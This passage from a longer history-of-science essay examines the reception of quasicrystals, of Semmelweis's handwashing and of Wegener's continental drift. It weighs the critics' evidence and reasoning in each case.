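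Cahn's opinion of the manuscript is a reason to believe Guttman. When Cahn read it in 1984, the data convinced him, but he told Shechtman that it was poorly written and that the discovery was hidden in it. The new phase took up half a paragraph in the middle of a conventional report on aluminium–manganese alloys. Cahn had the impression that Shechtman had written it this way to sneak the discovery past the referee. If he was right, the disbelief Shechtman had already met did more harm than the journal did, because it led him to write a paper whose main result a physicist could easily have missed. A metallurgy journal published the paper in June 1985.

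Meanwhile Cahn, Shechtman and Gratias wrote a short paper about the new phase alone. They left out Blech's model but kept him as an author. The Bureau's internal review board had to approve the paper before it could go to a journal, and its members disagreed. According to Cahn, they feared "another polywater", a supposed new form of water that had embarrassed the Bureau. Cahn's division chief, an old friend, asked why he would ruin his reputation by signing such a paper.

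The board asked local crystallographers for lectures on why five-fold symmetry was impossible. This was a natural precaution but of little use, because the paper accepted that a lattice cannot have five-fold symmetry. The board needed to know whether only a lattice could produce sharp diffraction spots, and lectures on lattices would not have answered that question.

The board's review seems to have taken about three weeks, although Cahn remembered it taking "a very long time". Gratias and Quiquandon place the end of the writing in mid-September, and *Physical Review Letters* received the manuscript on 9 October. The board's experience with polywater, a false claim that had been accepted, therefore delayed this correct claim very little. The journal published the paper on 12 November 1984. By then, two other journals, the review board and *Physical Review Letters* had formally considered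 the work, and as far as the record shows, none of them had concluded that it was wrong.

### Ridicule and rapid acceptance

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Shechtman met "complete opposition" before publication and even more criticism after it. His own lecture slides label 1982 to 1987 "Years of rejection". Yet he also told Riordon that scientists from around the world phoned him within days of publication to say they had made the alloy and seen the same thing (*Metallic Phase with Long-Range Orientational Order and No Translational Symmetry*, an article named after the 1984 paper).

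A French laboratory reproduced the work, and by January 1985 it had high-resolution images that were strong evidence against twinning. In February, Physics Today's *Forbidden fivefold symmetry may indicate quasicrystal phase* (1985) reported the discovery favourably and at length. The American Physical Society devoted a session to the subject in March, and researchers submitted about 300 papers on it that year. Gratias and Quiquandon write that no scientific revolution has ever been easier in Europe. But Gratias is not a neutral witness, and Steinhardt, in *'Quasicrystal' Investigation Is Mounting*, was still describing "a protracted debate" four years after the discovery was published.

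The two versions are mostly about different people. Before November 1984, few scientists outside Shechtman's circle had heard of the result, so the ridicule he remembers from those years probably came from a small number of colleagues and experts. Afterwards, resistance was strongest among crystallographers in the United States, many of whom stayed out of the field for years. Cahn, who blames this largely on Linus Pauling's influence, thought it was a pity because an expert crystallographer could have built a reputation by either debunking the claim or helping to develop it.

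At least one scientist could have announced the discovery earlier. A European professor told Shechtman that he had found the same diffraction pattern on a former student's slide, dated before April 1982. The student admitted that he had recognised what he had seen. He had kept quiet because he expected the professor to make him stay two more years to study it, not because a referee or colleague had rejected the claim.

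### The theory that was already there

Acceptance was quick partly because other scientists had already worked out much of the explanation. In the 1970s the mathematician Roger Penrose found two tile shapes that together cover a plane without repeating periodically. Alan Mackay, a crystallographer in London, suggested in 1981 that atoms might form such patterns, which "might go unrecognized if unexpected". The next year he marked the corners of a Penrose tiling on a mask, passed light through it and got a pattern of spots with ten-fold symmetry.

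At the University of Pennsylvania, the physicist Paul Steinhardt and his student Dov Levine calculated that a three-dimensional version of the Penrose tiling would give sharp diffraction spots with icosahedral symmetry. In the autumn of 1984 they saw Shechtman's pattern, which was almost identical to the one they had calculated. Their paper, which introduced the word "quasicrystal", appeared on 24 December, six weeks after his.

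Levine and Steinhardt had made their calculation without knowing about the alloy, so the agreement was strong evidence. An artefact was unlikely to match the positions of so many spots, just as a misprint in Price's newspaper was unlikely to produce one particular lottery number. They had also described a non-periodic structure that gives sharp spots, which removed the main theoretical objection. In Stent's terms, the discovery had been premature for the metallurgists at the Bureau in 1982, because they could not connect it to anything they accepted. Mackay was making that connection at almost the same time, but the metallurgists had not heard of his work.

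Accounts differ on how Steinhardt came to see the manuscript. NIST says he was asked to review it. The Academy says more vaguely that he "got the opportunity to read it" while the journal had it out for review by other scientists. Bernstein (2016), in *A world in a grain of sand*, a profile of Steinhardt, writes that a mutual friend brought him a copy while the paper was out for review. Gratias and Quiquandon write that one of the copies sent out for comment reached Steinhardt.

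The last two accounts are consistent, although one comes from a profile of Steinhardt and the other from an author of the paper. Steinhardt was therefore probably not a referee. If the editor had chosen him, peer review would deserve credit for finding one of the few people in the world able to recognise the structure. More probably, he learned of it through a friend.

### X-rays and a new definition

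The International Union of Crystallography would not change its definition of a crystal based on electron diffraction alone. Most of its members worked with X-rays and considered them more precise. To study a single crystal with X-rays, they needed a grain at least a fraction of a millimetre across, but Shechtman's grains measured about a thousandth of a millimetre. Researchers could take X-ray patterns of a powder, but its many grains face in all directions, so the pattern does not show five-fold symmetry directly.

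This demand came partly from professional habit and partly from uncertainty about the data. Physics Today noted in 1985 that nobody yet knew how sharp the spots were. If they were slightly blurred, the alloy might be a glass of the kind Blech had imagined, with its icosahedra aligned but otherwise disordered. It might also be an ordinary crystal with a very large unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats. Fast cooling left defects that blurred the spots, but slow cooling produced an ordinary crystal instead. A careful crystallographer at the time could accept all of Shechtman's measurements and still think quasiperiodic order unproven.

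In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and colleagues in Japan discovered an alloy of aluminium, copper and iron that remained a quasicrystal even when it cooled slowly, so researchers could now grow large, nearly perfect grains. That year Shechtman showed X-ray patterns from Japan and France at the Union's meeting in Perth, Australia. He recalls the response as "OK, Danny, now you are talking." The patterns gave crystallographers the X-ray data they preferred. The sharper spots also ruled out a glass and greatly increased the size of the unit cell that any periodic explanation would need.

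The Union set up a committee, which redefined a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram". Under this definition, a solid that gives sharp diffraction spots is a crystal whether or not its structure repeats. The wording comes from the Union's report for 1991, published in 1992, so histories give either year.

Under the old definition Shechtman had not found a crystal, and he did not claim in his paper that he had. Its title referred to a "metallic phase" with no translational symmetry, meaning its structure does not repeat. A definition can only settle what to call a solid, not whether it can exist. The old definition misled people because they also took it as a fact about every solid that gives sharp diffraction spots.

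### Pauling's twinned crystals

Pauling published his alternative in *Nature* in October 1985, proposing that the alloy consisted of cubic crystals with very large unit cells, twinned so that together they looked icosahedral. Shechtman's co-authors had already ruled out simple twins and had searched without success for a periodic structure with a unit cell up to 2.5 nanometres across, but Pauling's cell was slightly larger. Researchers at NIST later found his kind of twinning in a related alloy, where cubic crystals grew together with overall icosahedral symmetry, according to *Electron Diffraction Using Transmission Electron Microscopy*.

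Pauling's confidence was harder to justify. He put the chance that his cell was wrong at one in 10,000. Cahn objects that Pauling had fitted the powder data and ignored the published pattern from a single grain, which his structure could not explain. Pauling changed the structure in *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal* (1987), and proposed a much larger cell for an alloy of palladium, silicon and uranium in *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (1991).

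| Year | Edge of the cubic cell | Atoms in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2.67 nanometres | 1,168 |
| 1987 | 2.34 nanometres | 820 |
| 1991 | 5.62 nanometres | about 12,100 |

Shechtman describes this as a retreat to larger and larger cells. The smallest repeating block grew from 292 atoms in 1985 to 820 in 1987, although the second cell looks smaller than the first because the 1985 cell contained four copies of the block. Some of the increase in 1991 may reflect the different alloy.

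A periodic crystal with a large enough unit cell can imitate a quasicrystal to any desired accuracy. Diffraction data could therefore never refute every version of Pauling's idea, but better data could force him to propose larger cells. Bancel, Heiney and colleagues (1989), including Steinhardt, replied to him in *Comment on a paper by Linus Pauling*. According to Physics Today, Steinhardt, Heiney and their colleagues argued that each cell would need hundreds of thousands of atoms to imitate the best new quasicrystals. At that size, a periodic model has to reproduce quasiperiodic order over enormous distances and then add a repeat that nobody has observed. *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals* also notes that nobody had detected boundaries between the supposed twins.

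In 1985 Pauling had reasonable grounds for doubt, though not for odds of 10,000 to one. By the end of the decade he no longer did. In this dispute, people remember him mainly for the jibe that there are no quasicrystals, only quasi-scientists. Gratias and Quiquandon say he made it in his letter to *Nature*, while Shechtman says he made it at a chemistry conference at Stanford. Pauling was more careful in 1993, the year before he died, when he told Hargittai that he had no quarrel with the experiments, or even with the word "quasicrystal", but still maintained that the materials were twins of cubic crystals. According to Hargittai, respect for Pauling made many of his followers reluctant to abandon that view until Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in 2011.

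## Semmelweis and handwashing: an effect whose cause was disputed

Ignaz Semmelweis's critics mostly accepted his figures for deaths from childbed fever, but they doubted that handwashing had caused the decline, because deaths had often fallen before without any such measure. Handwashing had in fact reduced the deaths. Nearly all of the critics also rejected his theory of the disease, which was wrong in the form he gave it.

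### Two clinics in one hospital

Childbed fever, now called puerperal sepsis, is a bacterial infection that women can catch during or soon after birth. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Medical students trained in the first and midwives in the second. The first clinic admitted patients on four days of the week and the second on the other three, so the day a woman arrived determined which clinic she entered. Between 1840 and 1846, 9.8 women died for every 100 births in the first clinic and 3.6 in the second. *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth* (Loudon 2013, James Lind Library) calls this an accidental controlled trial.

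The trial had flaws. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, point out that women knew the first clinic's reputation and tried to avoid its admission days, and that healthier women probably managed this more often. This would have exaggerated the difference between the clinics. In bad months the first clinic also moved its sick patients to other wards, where their deaths did not count against it, which hid part of the difference.

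Students in the first clinic did autopsies each morning before examining women in the labour ward, while the midwives did no autopsies. In March 1847 the pathologist Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed much the same damage as the bodies of the dead mothers. Semmelweis, who had become assistant in the first clinic in 1846, concluded that students and doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" to their patients. Soap did not remove the smell of the autopsy room from their hands but a chlorine solution did, so in mid-May 1847 he made them wash with it.

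| Period | Arrangement | Deaths, first clinic | Deaths, second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833–1838 | Students and midwives in both clinics | 6–7% | 5.6% |
| 1840–1846 | Students in the first, midwives in the second | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| 1848 | Chlorine washing in the first | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1848–1859 | All years after washing began | 3.6% | 3.1% |

### The objection from coincidence

Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg, was visiting Vienna when the handwashing began. In April 1849 he published the first clinic's yearly figures, which are translated in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020). In each year from 1840 to 1846, at least 238 women died and mortality was above 7 per cent. In 1848, the first full year of handwashing, 45 women died and mortality was 1.27 per cent.

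An 1850 editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris* replied that the doctrine did not follow from the figures, because something quite different could have caused the fall after handwashing. It cited "the capricious and singular fluctuations of epidemics", since epidemics of childbed fever rose and fell by themselves. The editorial judged the doctrine unproven rather than false. Johann Klein, the professor in charge of the first clinic, and a professor in Copenhagen named Levy made the same objection. Levy added that the matter under a doctor's fingernails was too little to kill anyone.

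At the end of 1847 this was a strong objection. Monthly mortality in the first clinic had ranged from under 1 per cent to over 22 per cent in 1841 alone. In January, February and March 1847, before anyone washed in chlorine, it stayed below 4 per cent, then jumped to 18 per cent in April. It fell to about 2 per cent in June, after the washing began, but was back above 4 per cent between September and November. Mortality averaged 3.0 per cent over the first seven months of washing, no better than in the first three months of the year.

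Ferdinand von Hebra, a Viennese colleague who supported Semmelweis, weakened the case further when he announced the discovery that December. He reported a fall from 18 per cent to 2.45 per cent, but Kadar and Croft note that he had used only April and May as the period before handwashing. Anyone who knew the winter figures could see that the comparison was unfair.

Semmelweis had an explanation for each month in which mortality seemed not to fit his theory. From late October 1846 to 20 March 1847 another man, Breit, had held his post, and Breit and his students seldom did autopsies. Semmelweis did many, and mortality rose again when he returned. Stang and colleagues compare this to taking a patient off a suspect drug and then giving it again. Semmelweis blamed September's deaths on careless students. In October a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb lay in the bed where the ward round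 began, and 11 of the 12 women whom the doctors examined after her fell ill. Semmelweis then required doctors to wash their hands between patients as well. He blamed November's deaths on a patient with an infected knee.

The October outbreak is hard to attribute to chance. But Semmelweis arrived at all these explanations after the deaths had occurred, and a critic could reasonably distrust a theory to which he added a new source of infection whenever deaths rose.

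### What the second clinic showed

By early 1849 the objection was much weaker. Mortality in the first clinic averaged 2.0 per cent from June 1847 to February 1849, compared with 11.3 per cent from July 1840 to October 1846. In *How dramatic were the effects of handwashing on maternal mortality*, La Rochelle and Julien (2013) fitted a statistical model to the monthly figures, allowing for the seasons and for each month's tendency to resemble the last. They estimated that mortality fell by 8.9 percentage points when the washing began, a fall very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0042). Griffiths, in the statistics magazine *Significance*, used a similar model and put the fall at 77 per cent, with a margin of error from 21 to 93 per cent, which gives some idea of how much the natural fluctuations matter.

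Neither model uses data from the second clinic, which offers a more direct test. If an epidemic in the city had died down, deaths should have fallen in both clinics, and they did. Nobody washed in chlorine in the second clinic while Semmelweis was assistant, yet mortality there fell from 3.6 per cent to 1.3 per cent in 1848, so the critics were right that something else was reducing deaths.

Whatever lowered mortality in the second clinic was not enough to explain the fall in the first, where 45 of the 3,556 women admitted in 1848 died. If the same influence had cut the first clinic's mortality in the same proportion, the rate would have dropped from 9.8 to about 3.6 per cent, or roughly 129 deaths. If it had instead lowered the rate by 2.3 percentage points, as in the second clinic, about 268 women would have died. On these rough assumptions, handwashing saved between about 80 and 220 lives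 that year.

Some doctors had another explanation for the difference between the clinics. Eduard Lumpe, who had also worked in the Vienna clinics, attributed it to a general epidemic influence combined with a local miasma, a kind of bad air peculiar to one place (Scholl 2012, *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*). This could explain why the first clinic had more deaths, but not why the difference disappeared in 1848. Wieger's article also reported that the hospital authorities had once exchanged the two clinics' wards and the deaths followed the first clinic into its new rooms, which was good evidence against Lumpe's explanation.

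Stang and colleagues calculate that unrecorded deaths could explain the whole fall since 1846 only if the first clinic had left out 360 deaths in 1848, eight times the number it reported. Semmelweis also stated that in June 1847 the clinic stopped transferring sick women elsewhere, so its later records should be more complete than its earlier ones. The new practice contradicts his claim that only the washing had changed, although it would have made the benefit look smaller than it was. Among newborn babies, the gap in mortality between the clinics shrank from 3.9 percentage points to 1.0.

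The hospital's older records show the same pattern. From 1784 to 1822, when the hospital did no routine autopsies, 1.3 per cent of mothers died. In the ten years after Klein introduced routine autopsies, 5.3 per cent died. None of these comparisons is conclusive on its own, but by 1850 a critic who attributed them to coincidence had to assume several separate coincidences.

### The practice and the theory

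Semmelweis claimed that washing in chlorine prevents many deaths, and that every case of childbed fever has one cause, decaying organic matter that enters the blood. His contemporaries judged the two claims together. He thought this matter could come from corpses, discharges from living patients or scraps of placenta left in the womb. By the time of his book, dated 1861, he had defined childbed fever as a fever that results from absorbing it. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract*, explain that this struck other doctors as close to nonsense because those doctors defined diseases by symptoms or by damage to the body, and a disease defined that way can have many causes. One early critic complained that Semmelweis had solved the problem with a verbal trick.

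The fall in deaths supports the first claim much better than the second. Scholl points out that deaths would have fallen just the same if decaying matter had played no part and small amounts of chlorine solution on doctors' hands had cured childbed fever directly. Semmelweis tried to supply the missing evidence by putting pus and similar fluids into the wombs of nine rabbits, most of which showed damage like that in the dead mothers. But he used far larger amounts than a hand could carry, and apparently had no untreated rabbits for comparison. Friedrich Scanzoni, one of his main opponents, thought it trivial that such treatment would poison an animal. A second series, by the physiologist Ernst Brücke, gave ambiguous results, and Wieger's rabbits did not become infected.

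The first claim was correct, but the second was wrong as Semmelweis stated it, because bacteria cause the disease and decaying matter is dangerous when it carries them. About 30 years later, Louis Pasteur grew streptococci from the blood of a woman with the disease. But doctors now define an infectious disease by a single necessary cause, as Semmelweis wanted to. Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory*, found that nearly everyone who responded to Semmelweis's work, including the people usually counted as his supporters, explicitly rejected its central assumption, and they were right that he had not proved it.

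Carl Braun, who took over as assistant in 1849, judged the two claims separately. He listed 30 possible causes of childbed fever and put infection from corpses 28th, though he gave it nearly a third of his discussion. He opposed Semmelweis's theory for the rest of his career. But he wrote that he strictly enforced handwashing, even in the second clinic, and that no student who had touched a corpse should examine a patient on the same day.

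The death rates support Braun, at least at first. *Semmelweis and the aetiology of puerperal sepsis 160 years on* (Noakes and colleagues, 2008) states that handwashing stopped after Semmelweis left Vienna and that mortality rose. But Jadraque and Carter, using the monthly figures, found only 66 more deaths under Braun up to the end of 1853 than Semmelweis's own rate would have produced. A return to the 1846 rate would have meant about 2,200 more. Their count leaves out 1854, when mortality in the first clinic reached 9.1 per cent, which Lynøe and colleagues attribute to half-hearted washing. From 1848 to 1859 mortality in the two clinics stayed close, so the old gap never returned for long, but both did much worse over the period than in 1848. Braun's warning that doctors should not trust the washing blindly seems sensible.

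### Why historians disagree

Philosophers of science have long used Semmelweis as a model of good reasoning, which makes it puzzling that so many doctors rejected him. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, Tulodziecki (2013) answers that Semmelweis did not reason especially well. One reason Tulodziecki gives is that Semmelweis had twice before claimed to have found the only cause of childbed fever, so his colleagues had grounds to distrust his final claim. For this point, Tulodziecki drew on earlier work by Loudon, who considered Semmelweis dogmatic and his book muddled and combative but had no doubt that the handwashing worked.

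Kadar and Croft reply that Semmelweis never published the supposed earlier versions of his theory. When he first presented it in public, in May 1850, it already included sources of infection other than corpses. Wieger had written a year earlier about a midwife who infected many women with one dirty sponge. This convincingly answers the charge that Semmelweis kept changing his theory in public, but it doesn't settle how well he reasoned.

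Scholl defends Semmelweis's reasoning more fully. Semmelweis's book contains many tables that later editors cut because they seemed repetitive. Scholl shows that ten of them sort the same months in different ways to test whether mortality rose and fell with overcrowding, a popular explanation at the time. Semmelweis concluded that it did not. Stang and colleagues found that it did, once they used only the months when the clinics were no longer sending sick women elsewhere. Semmelweis's method was sound, but poor records led him to the wrong answer.

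For Lynøe and colleagues, the main trouble was timing. They argue that Hebra published too early, with poor figures and a theory that still covered only corpses, and that this turned opinion against a sound result. Semmelweis might have succeeded, they suggest, if he had treated handwashing as a "black box" and reported only what the doctors did and how many women died. Levy's hostile letter was indeed a response to the early figures. (Kadar and Croft say that nobody is known to have responded to Hebra, which seems to be a mistake.)

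Better figures did not persuade the Paris editorial writer, who dismissed the 1848 results as a possible coincidence. Lynøe and colleagues write that these results remained unpublished until 1861, but Wieger had published them in 1849. Leaving out Semmelweis's theory would not have answered the editorial's objection, because the writer doubted the effect itself. Kadar and Croft therefore have the best evidence of what critics said, although one editorial, Klein's papers and a few letters cannot show what most European doctors thought.

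### Washing without believing

The Paris editorial asked for more proof than handwashing needed. Under the threshold rule, how sure a doctor had to be before washing depended on the harm each error would do. Suppose that a year of useless washing, with its lost time and sore hands, was as bad as one death, which is surely an overestimate. If washing worked, going without it led to about 80 deaths a year, on the lower of the two estimates above. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 80), or just over 1 per cent. Even a doctor who was 95 per cent sure that the fall was a coincidence should have washed his hands. The editorial allowed that the doctrine might be true, which probably meant a chance well above 1 per cent.

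Accepting the theory had greater drawbacks. It implied that doctors had infected thousands of their own patients, and if it was wrong, it could have drawn attention away from other causes. Doctors could wash without accepting it, as Braun did, so the fact that he washed does not prove that he was convinced. Jadraque and Carter go too far when they infer from his washing that doubts about the practice played no part in the opposition to Semmelweis, since Klein, for one, had expressed such doubts.

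The refusal to investigate is much harder to defend than the doubt. In 1848 Josef Skoda, a leading Viennese physician, proposed a faculty commission to examine the results. Its inquiry was to cover women who had given birth in the street on their way to the hospital, who seemed to catch the disease less often. The faculty left Klein off the commission. He protested, the ministry intervened, and the commission never began work. Jadraque and Carter describe a power struggle in which Skoda and other younger professors used Semmelweis's success against Klein and his generation. That may explain Klein's protest, but the inquiry would have taken little effort and might have resolved his own objection.

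### Later practice and the "Semmelweis reflex"

It is uncertain how many doctors took up handwashing. Allchin, in *The Tragic Hero of Childbed Fever*, writes that the practice spread through England and much of Germany even as doctors rejected Semmelweis's theory. Loudon thinks Semmelweis had very little effect on obstetrics. Some of the handwashing in Britain was probably not due to him, because Alexander Gordon, a doctor in Aberdeen, had argued as early as 1795 that doctors and midwives carried childbed fever from patient to patient.

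Maternity hospitals adopted routine antisepsis in the 1880s, after researchers had shown that bacteria cause disease. Obstetricians copied the methods Joseph Lister had introduced in surgery, and mortality in those hospitals fell steeply within a few years. Lister had worked from Pasteur's discoveries and did not hear of Semmelweis until much later. *Searching for Semmelweis* describes a display at the Semmelweis museum in Budapest that includes a tribute falsely attributed to Lister.

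Loudon dates the heroic legend of Semmelweis to a Hungarian doctor's paper of 1887. *Reverse gullibility and scientific evidence* (1996), an article in a medical journal, gives a typical modern version, in which Semmelweis cut the death rate from 18 per cent to almost 1 and his profession "degraded, defrocked, and driven to death" him. The 18 per cent matches the rate for a single month, April 1847. The hospital did not renew his post when it ran out in 1849, but he became a professor in Pest in 1855. He died in an asylum in 1865. Historians still argue about the nature of his illness, and there is no good evidence that his critics caused it. In earlier letters, he had called one opponent a murderer and accused another of taking part in a massacre.

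The legend also gave rise to the term "Semmelweis reflex", for an automatic tendency to reject new evidence because it contradicts established beliefs. The term fits Semmelweis's own case badly. His critics gave reasons, some of them good, and at least one enforced the handwashing while arguing against the theory, which he would hardly have done if he were acting on reflex. The term also labels the rejection without explaining it. People usually apply it after a claim has turned out to be right, so it doesn't help anyone judge a claim that is still open.

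## Continental drift: a pattern without an accepted mechanism

When Alfred Wegener argued that the continents had moved, geologists faced a striking pattern with no agreed cause, much as Semmelweis's critics had. But nobody could observe a continent moving, as they could deaths on a ward. Wegener inferred drift from rocks and fossils, and other explanations could account for many of the same facts. He was right that the continents had moved thousands of kilometres, but wrong about what had moved them, when the northern ones had separated and how fast they were moving. His critics had good reason to object on all three points.

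### Coasts, fossils and ancient ice

In 1910 Wegener noticed in a new atlas of the Atlantic how well the edges of Africa and South America matched, even under water. The next year he read that fossils also suggested the two continents had once been connected. He published his theory in a paper in 1912 and a book in 1915, which he revised three times before he died in 1930.

O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, describes the evidence in Wegener's book. The Cape Mountains of South Africa run from east to west, and Wegener found their continuation south of Buenos Aires. Ancient rocks in Brazil matched those on the west coast of Africa, and old mountain belts in Europe lined up with others in North America. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges fit and whose lines of print continue across the tear. The comparison is a good one because, if the coasts matched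 only by chance, there would be no reason for the mountains behind them to line up as well.

The fossils included *Glossopteris*, a fern-like plant that geologists had found in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. Many palaeontologists already believed that land had once joined these places. Wegener took his dates for the end of each connection from a published survey of the opinions of 20 of them.

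About 300 million years ago, glaciers left deposits on southern lands, parts of which now lie in the tropics. The deposits are now much too far apart for one polar ice cap to have reached them all, but one could have covered them if the continents had lain together around the South Pole. The British geologist Arthur Holmes thought this evidence decisive. His paper *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, based on a 1928 lecture, cites a climate writer's conclusion that no rearrangement of land and water could have put ice in those regions.

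### Sunken continents and land bridges

Wegener's critics had another way to explain the fossils. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess had taught that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, that its surface wrinkled into mountains like the skin of a drying apple, and that whole continents had collapsed to form ocean floors. On this view, Africa and South America had never moved, but the land that once joined them had sunk.

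Wegener (1920), in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, the second edition of his book, attacked this theory with a short calculation. Geologists had recently found that the Alps contained far more folded rock than they had thought, perhaps enough to cover a strip 1,200 kilometres wide. That is 3 per cent of the Earth's circumference. Rock and iron shrink by about 0.0000125 of their length for each degree of cooling, so the Earth would have had to cool by

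0.03 / 0.0000125 = 2,400 degrees

to produce only the most recent mountains. Physicists had also found that radioactive elements heat the Earth from within, so it might not be cooling at all.

Wegener's other argument relied on isostasy, the principle that the crust floats on denser material below. Scandinavia, for example, is still rising because the ice sheet that once pressed it down has melted. Continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, so they cannot sink to the bottom of the sea.

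Most American geologists already believed that the continents and oceans were permanent, and preferred narrow land bridges to sunken continents. In the early 1930s Charles Schuchert of Yale and Bailey Willis of Stanford proposed that thin strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between continents and later subsided. American geologists widely accepted this explanation, although Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, calls it patently ad hoc, since the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain.

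Land bridges would explain the shared fossils about as well as joined continents would, so the fossils alone barely favored either theory (their likelihood ratio was near 1). The evidence of ancient glaciers in India was stronger, because land bridges would not have moved India closer to the South Pole.

### Forces that were far too weak

Wegener suggested two forces that might move continents. The Earth bulges at the equator because it rotates, and this gives a floating continent a slight push towards the equator, which he called *Polflucht*, or flight from the poles. He also thought the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon dragged continents westward. In his account, the ocean floor resisted the Americas as they ploughed through it, crumpling their front edges into the Rockies and the Andes.

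Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, calculated how strong these forces were. According to Holmes, who accepted his figures, the pole-flight force came to at most 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, about the pressure under five centimetres of water. For comparison, a mountain range three kilometres high presses on the rock beneath it with

density × gravity × height = 2.7 × 981 × 300,000 ≈ 800 million dynes per square centimetre

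To raise such a range, a force would have to overcome roughly this pressure, which is about 160,000 times what the pole-flight force could supply. The tidal force would have to be 10 billion times stronger to have the effect Wegener proposed, and tides that strong would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year.

Jeffreys also objected to the idea that continents plough through the sea floor. He argued that a floor weak enough to let a continent through would be too weak to crumple the continent's edge into mountains. Wegener replied that some materials, such as sealing wax, are brittle under a sudden blow but flow under slow pressure. This is true and became important later, but it does not answer the objection, because a floor that slowly flows out of the way will not crumple anything.

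In 1924 Jeffreys published a textbook that became the standard work on the physics of the Earth. According to Linda Hall Library's *Harold Jeffreys* (2020), he gave drift one paragraph in an appendix and called it "impossible". His calculations show that tides and pole-flight cannot push continents through the ocean floor. To conclude that continents cannot move at all, he also had to assume that no stronger force existed and that the ocean floor stayed still while they moved. Both assumptions were wrong, because heat inside the Earth drives the motion and continents travel with the ocean floor as parts of the same plates. Jeffreys's result applied to fewer cases than he thought, as did the theorem about lattices that crystallographers cited against Shechtman.

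### The Greenland longitudes

Wegener put the separation of Europe from North America far too late. Most of the fossil evidence in his survey pointed to the Jurassic period, well over 100 million years ago, but he misread it. He also matched ridges of debris left by recent glaciers in Europe with similar ridges in North America, as if one ice sheet had covered both continents before the ocean opened. Rollin Chamberlin, a geologist at Chicago, called this matching "ludicrous". British scientists at a meeting in Hull disagreed with each other about drift, but all thought Wegener had made the North Atlantic much too young.

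For an ocean 3,000 kilometres wide to open in two million years, the continents on either side would have to separate at 1.5 metres a year, which surveyors should be able to detect. Wegener compared old longitudes from Greenland with those measured by a Danish expedition of 1906 to 1908, on which he had served. In the preface to his 1920 edition, he admitted that measurements had not yet shown Europe and North America moving apart, but called the Greenland result a brilliant confirmation.

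The Greenland figures implied a drift of many metres a year, whereas Oreskes puts the average speed of the plates at 3 to 10 centimetres a year. Surveyors worked out longitude by comparing local time with the time at a known place, and in north-east Greenland an error of one second shifts the result by about 120 metres. The real movement over a century would have been only a few metres, so the change Wegener saw came from timing errors. He found it convincing because he had misdated the separation and so expected rapid drift.

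His critics were right about every point in the left-hand column below, but none of these points showed that the continents had stayed still.

| Correct objection | Why the continents could still have moved |
|---|---|
| Tides and pole-flight are far too weak | A different force moves them |
| Continents cannot plough through the ocean floor | The ocean floor moves with them |
| The North Atlantic is much older than Wegener said | It opened earlier and more slowly |
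| The Greenland longitudes are unreliable | Drift was too slow for such measurements to detect |

### The American symposium of 1926

The best-known confrontation over drift took place in New York on the evening of 15 November 1926, at a symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists. Its convener, the Dutch geologist and oil executive Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured drift and hoped to persuade his American colleagues to take it seriously. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, notes that Wegener was not there, although some histories describe him sitting quietly and smoking his pipe. Krill found no surviving record of who attended or what they said. Historians rely on a book of papers published in March 1928, for which van der Gracht had sought extra contributions from Europe.

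O'Hara counts seven Americans against drift in the book and one in favour. Some of the opponents' arguments were good. Chester Longwell of Yale pointed out that coastlines can match by accident, and compared the shape of Australia with that of the Arabian Sea. Others were weaker. Schuchert moved plasticine continents around a globe and found that pushing North America against Europe opened a gap of 600 miles between Alaska and Siberia, where animals had once crossed. Wegener replied that the gap disappears if North America is rotated as well as slid across. Schuchert also complained that the rocks of Ireland and Newfoundland did not match, but geologists now think they fit Wegener's reconstruction.

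Many historians believe that this symposium turned Americans against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, arguing that Americans had already discussed drift extensively before 1926 and that the hostile papers were not well argued. It is probably right about the timing. Van der Gracht had written to encourage Schuchert to attend because Schuchert was already a known opponent. In 1922 the seismologist Harry Fielding Reid had reviewed Wegener's book and placed it in a long line of failed attempts to deduce the Earth's features from a hypothesis.

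The theory fared better elsewhere, though many Europeans also rejected it and Jeffreys, its most damaging critic, was British. In Switzerland, Émile Argand used it to explain the Alps as the result of a collision between Africa and Europe. In South Africa, Alexander du Toit supported it. He spent five months in South America in 1923, with American funding, comparing the rocks there with those he had mapped at home, and listed dozens of similarities in a 1927 book. Schuchert, reviewing the book in a journal he helped to edit, counted 51 and conceded that quite a number were real. But he wrote that geologists had long known about such resemblances and had other explanations for them.

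O'Hara thinks familiarity with the evidence accounts for much of the difference in how geologists in different countries received drift. The best evidence was in the southern hemisphere, where few Americans had worked. This may explain why most American geologists were unpersuaded, but it doesn't explain Schuchert's response, since he had read du Toit's evidence closely enough to count it.

### Did drift need a mechanism?

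According to *The shifting fortunes of drift* in Times Higher Education, the standard textbook explanation is that geologists dismissed drift because it had no credible cause. If so, they might have been reasonable to dismiss it. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought*, quotes a version of this explanation that adds a second reason, that the theory was hard to test with the techniques then available.

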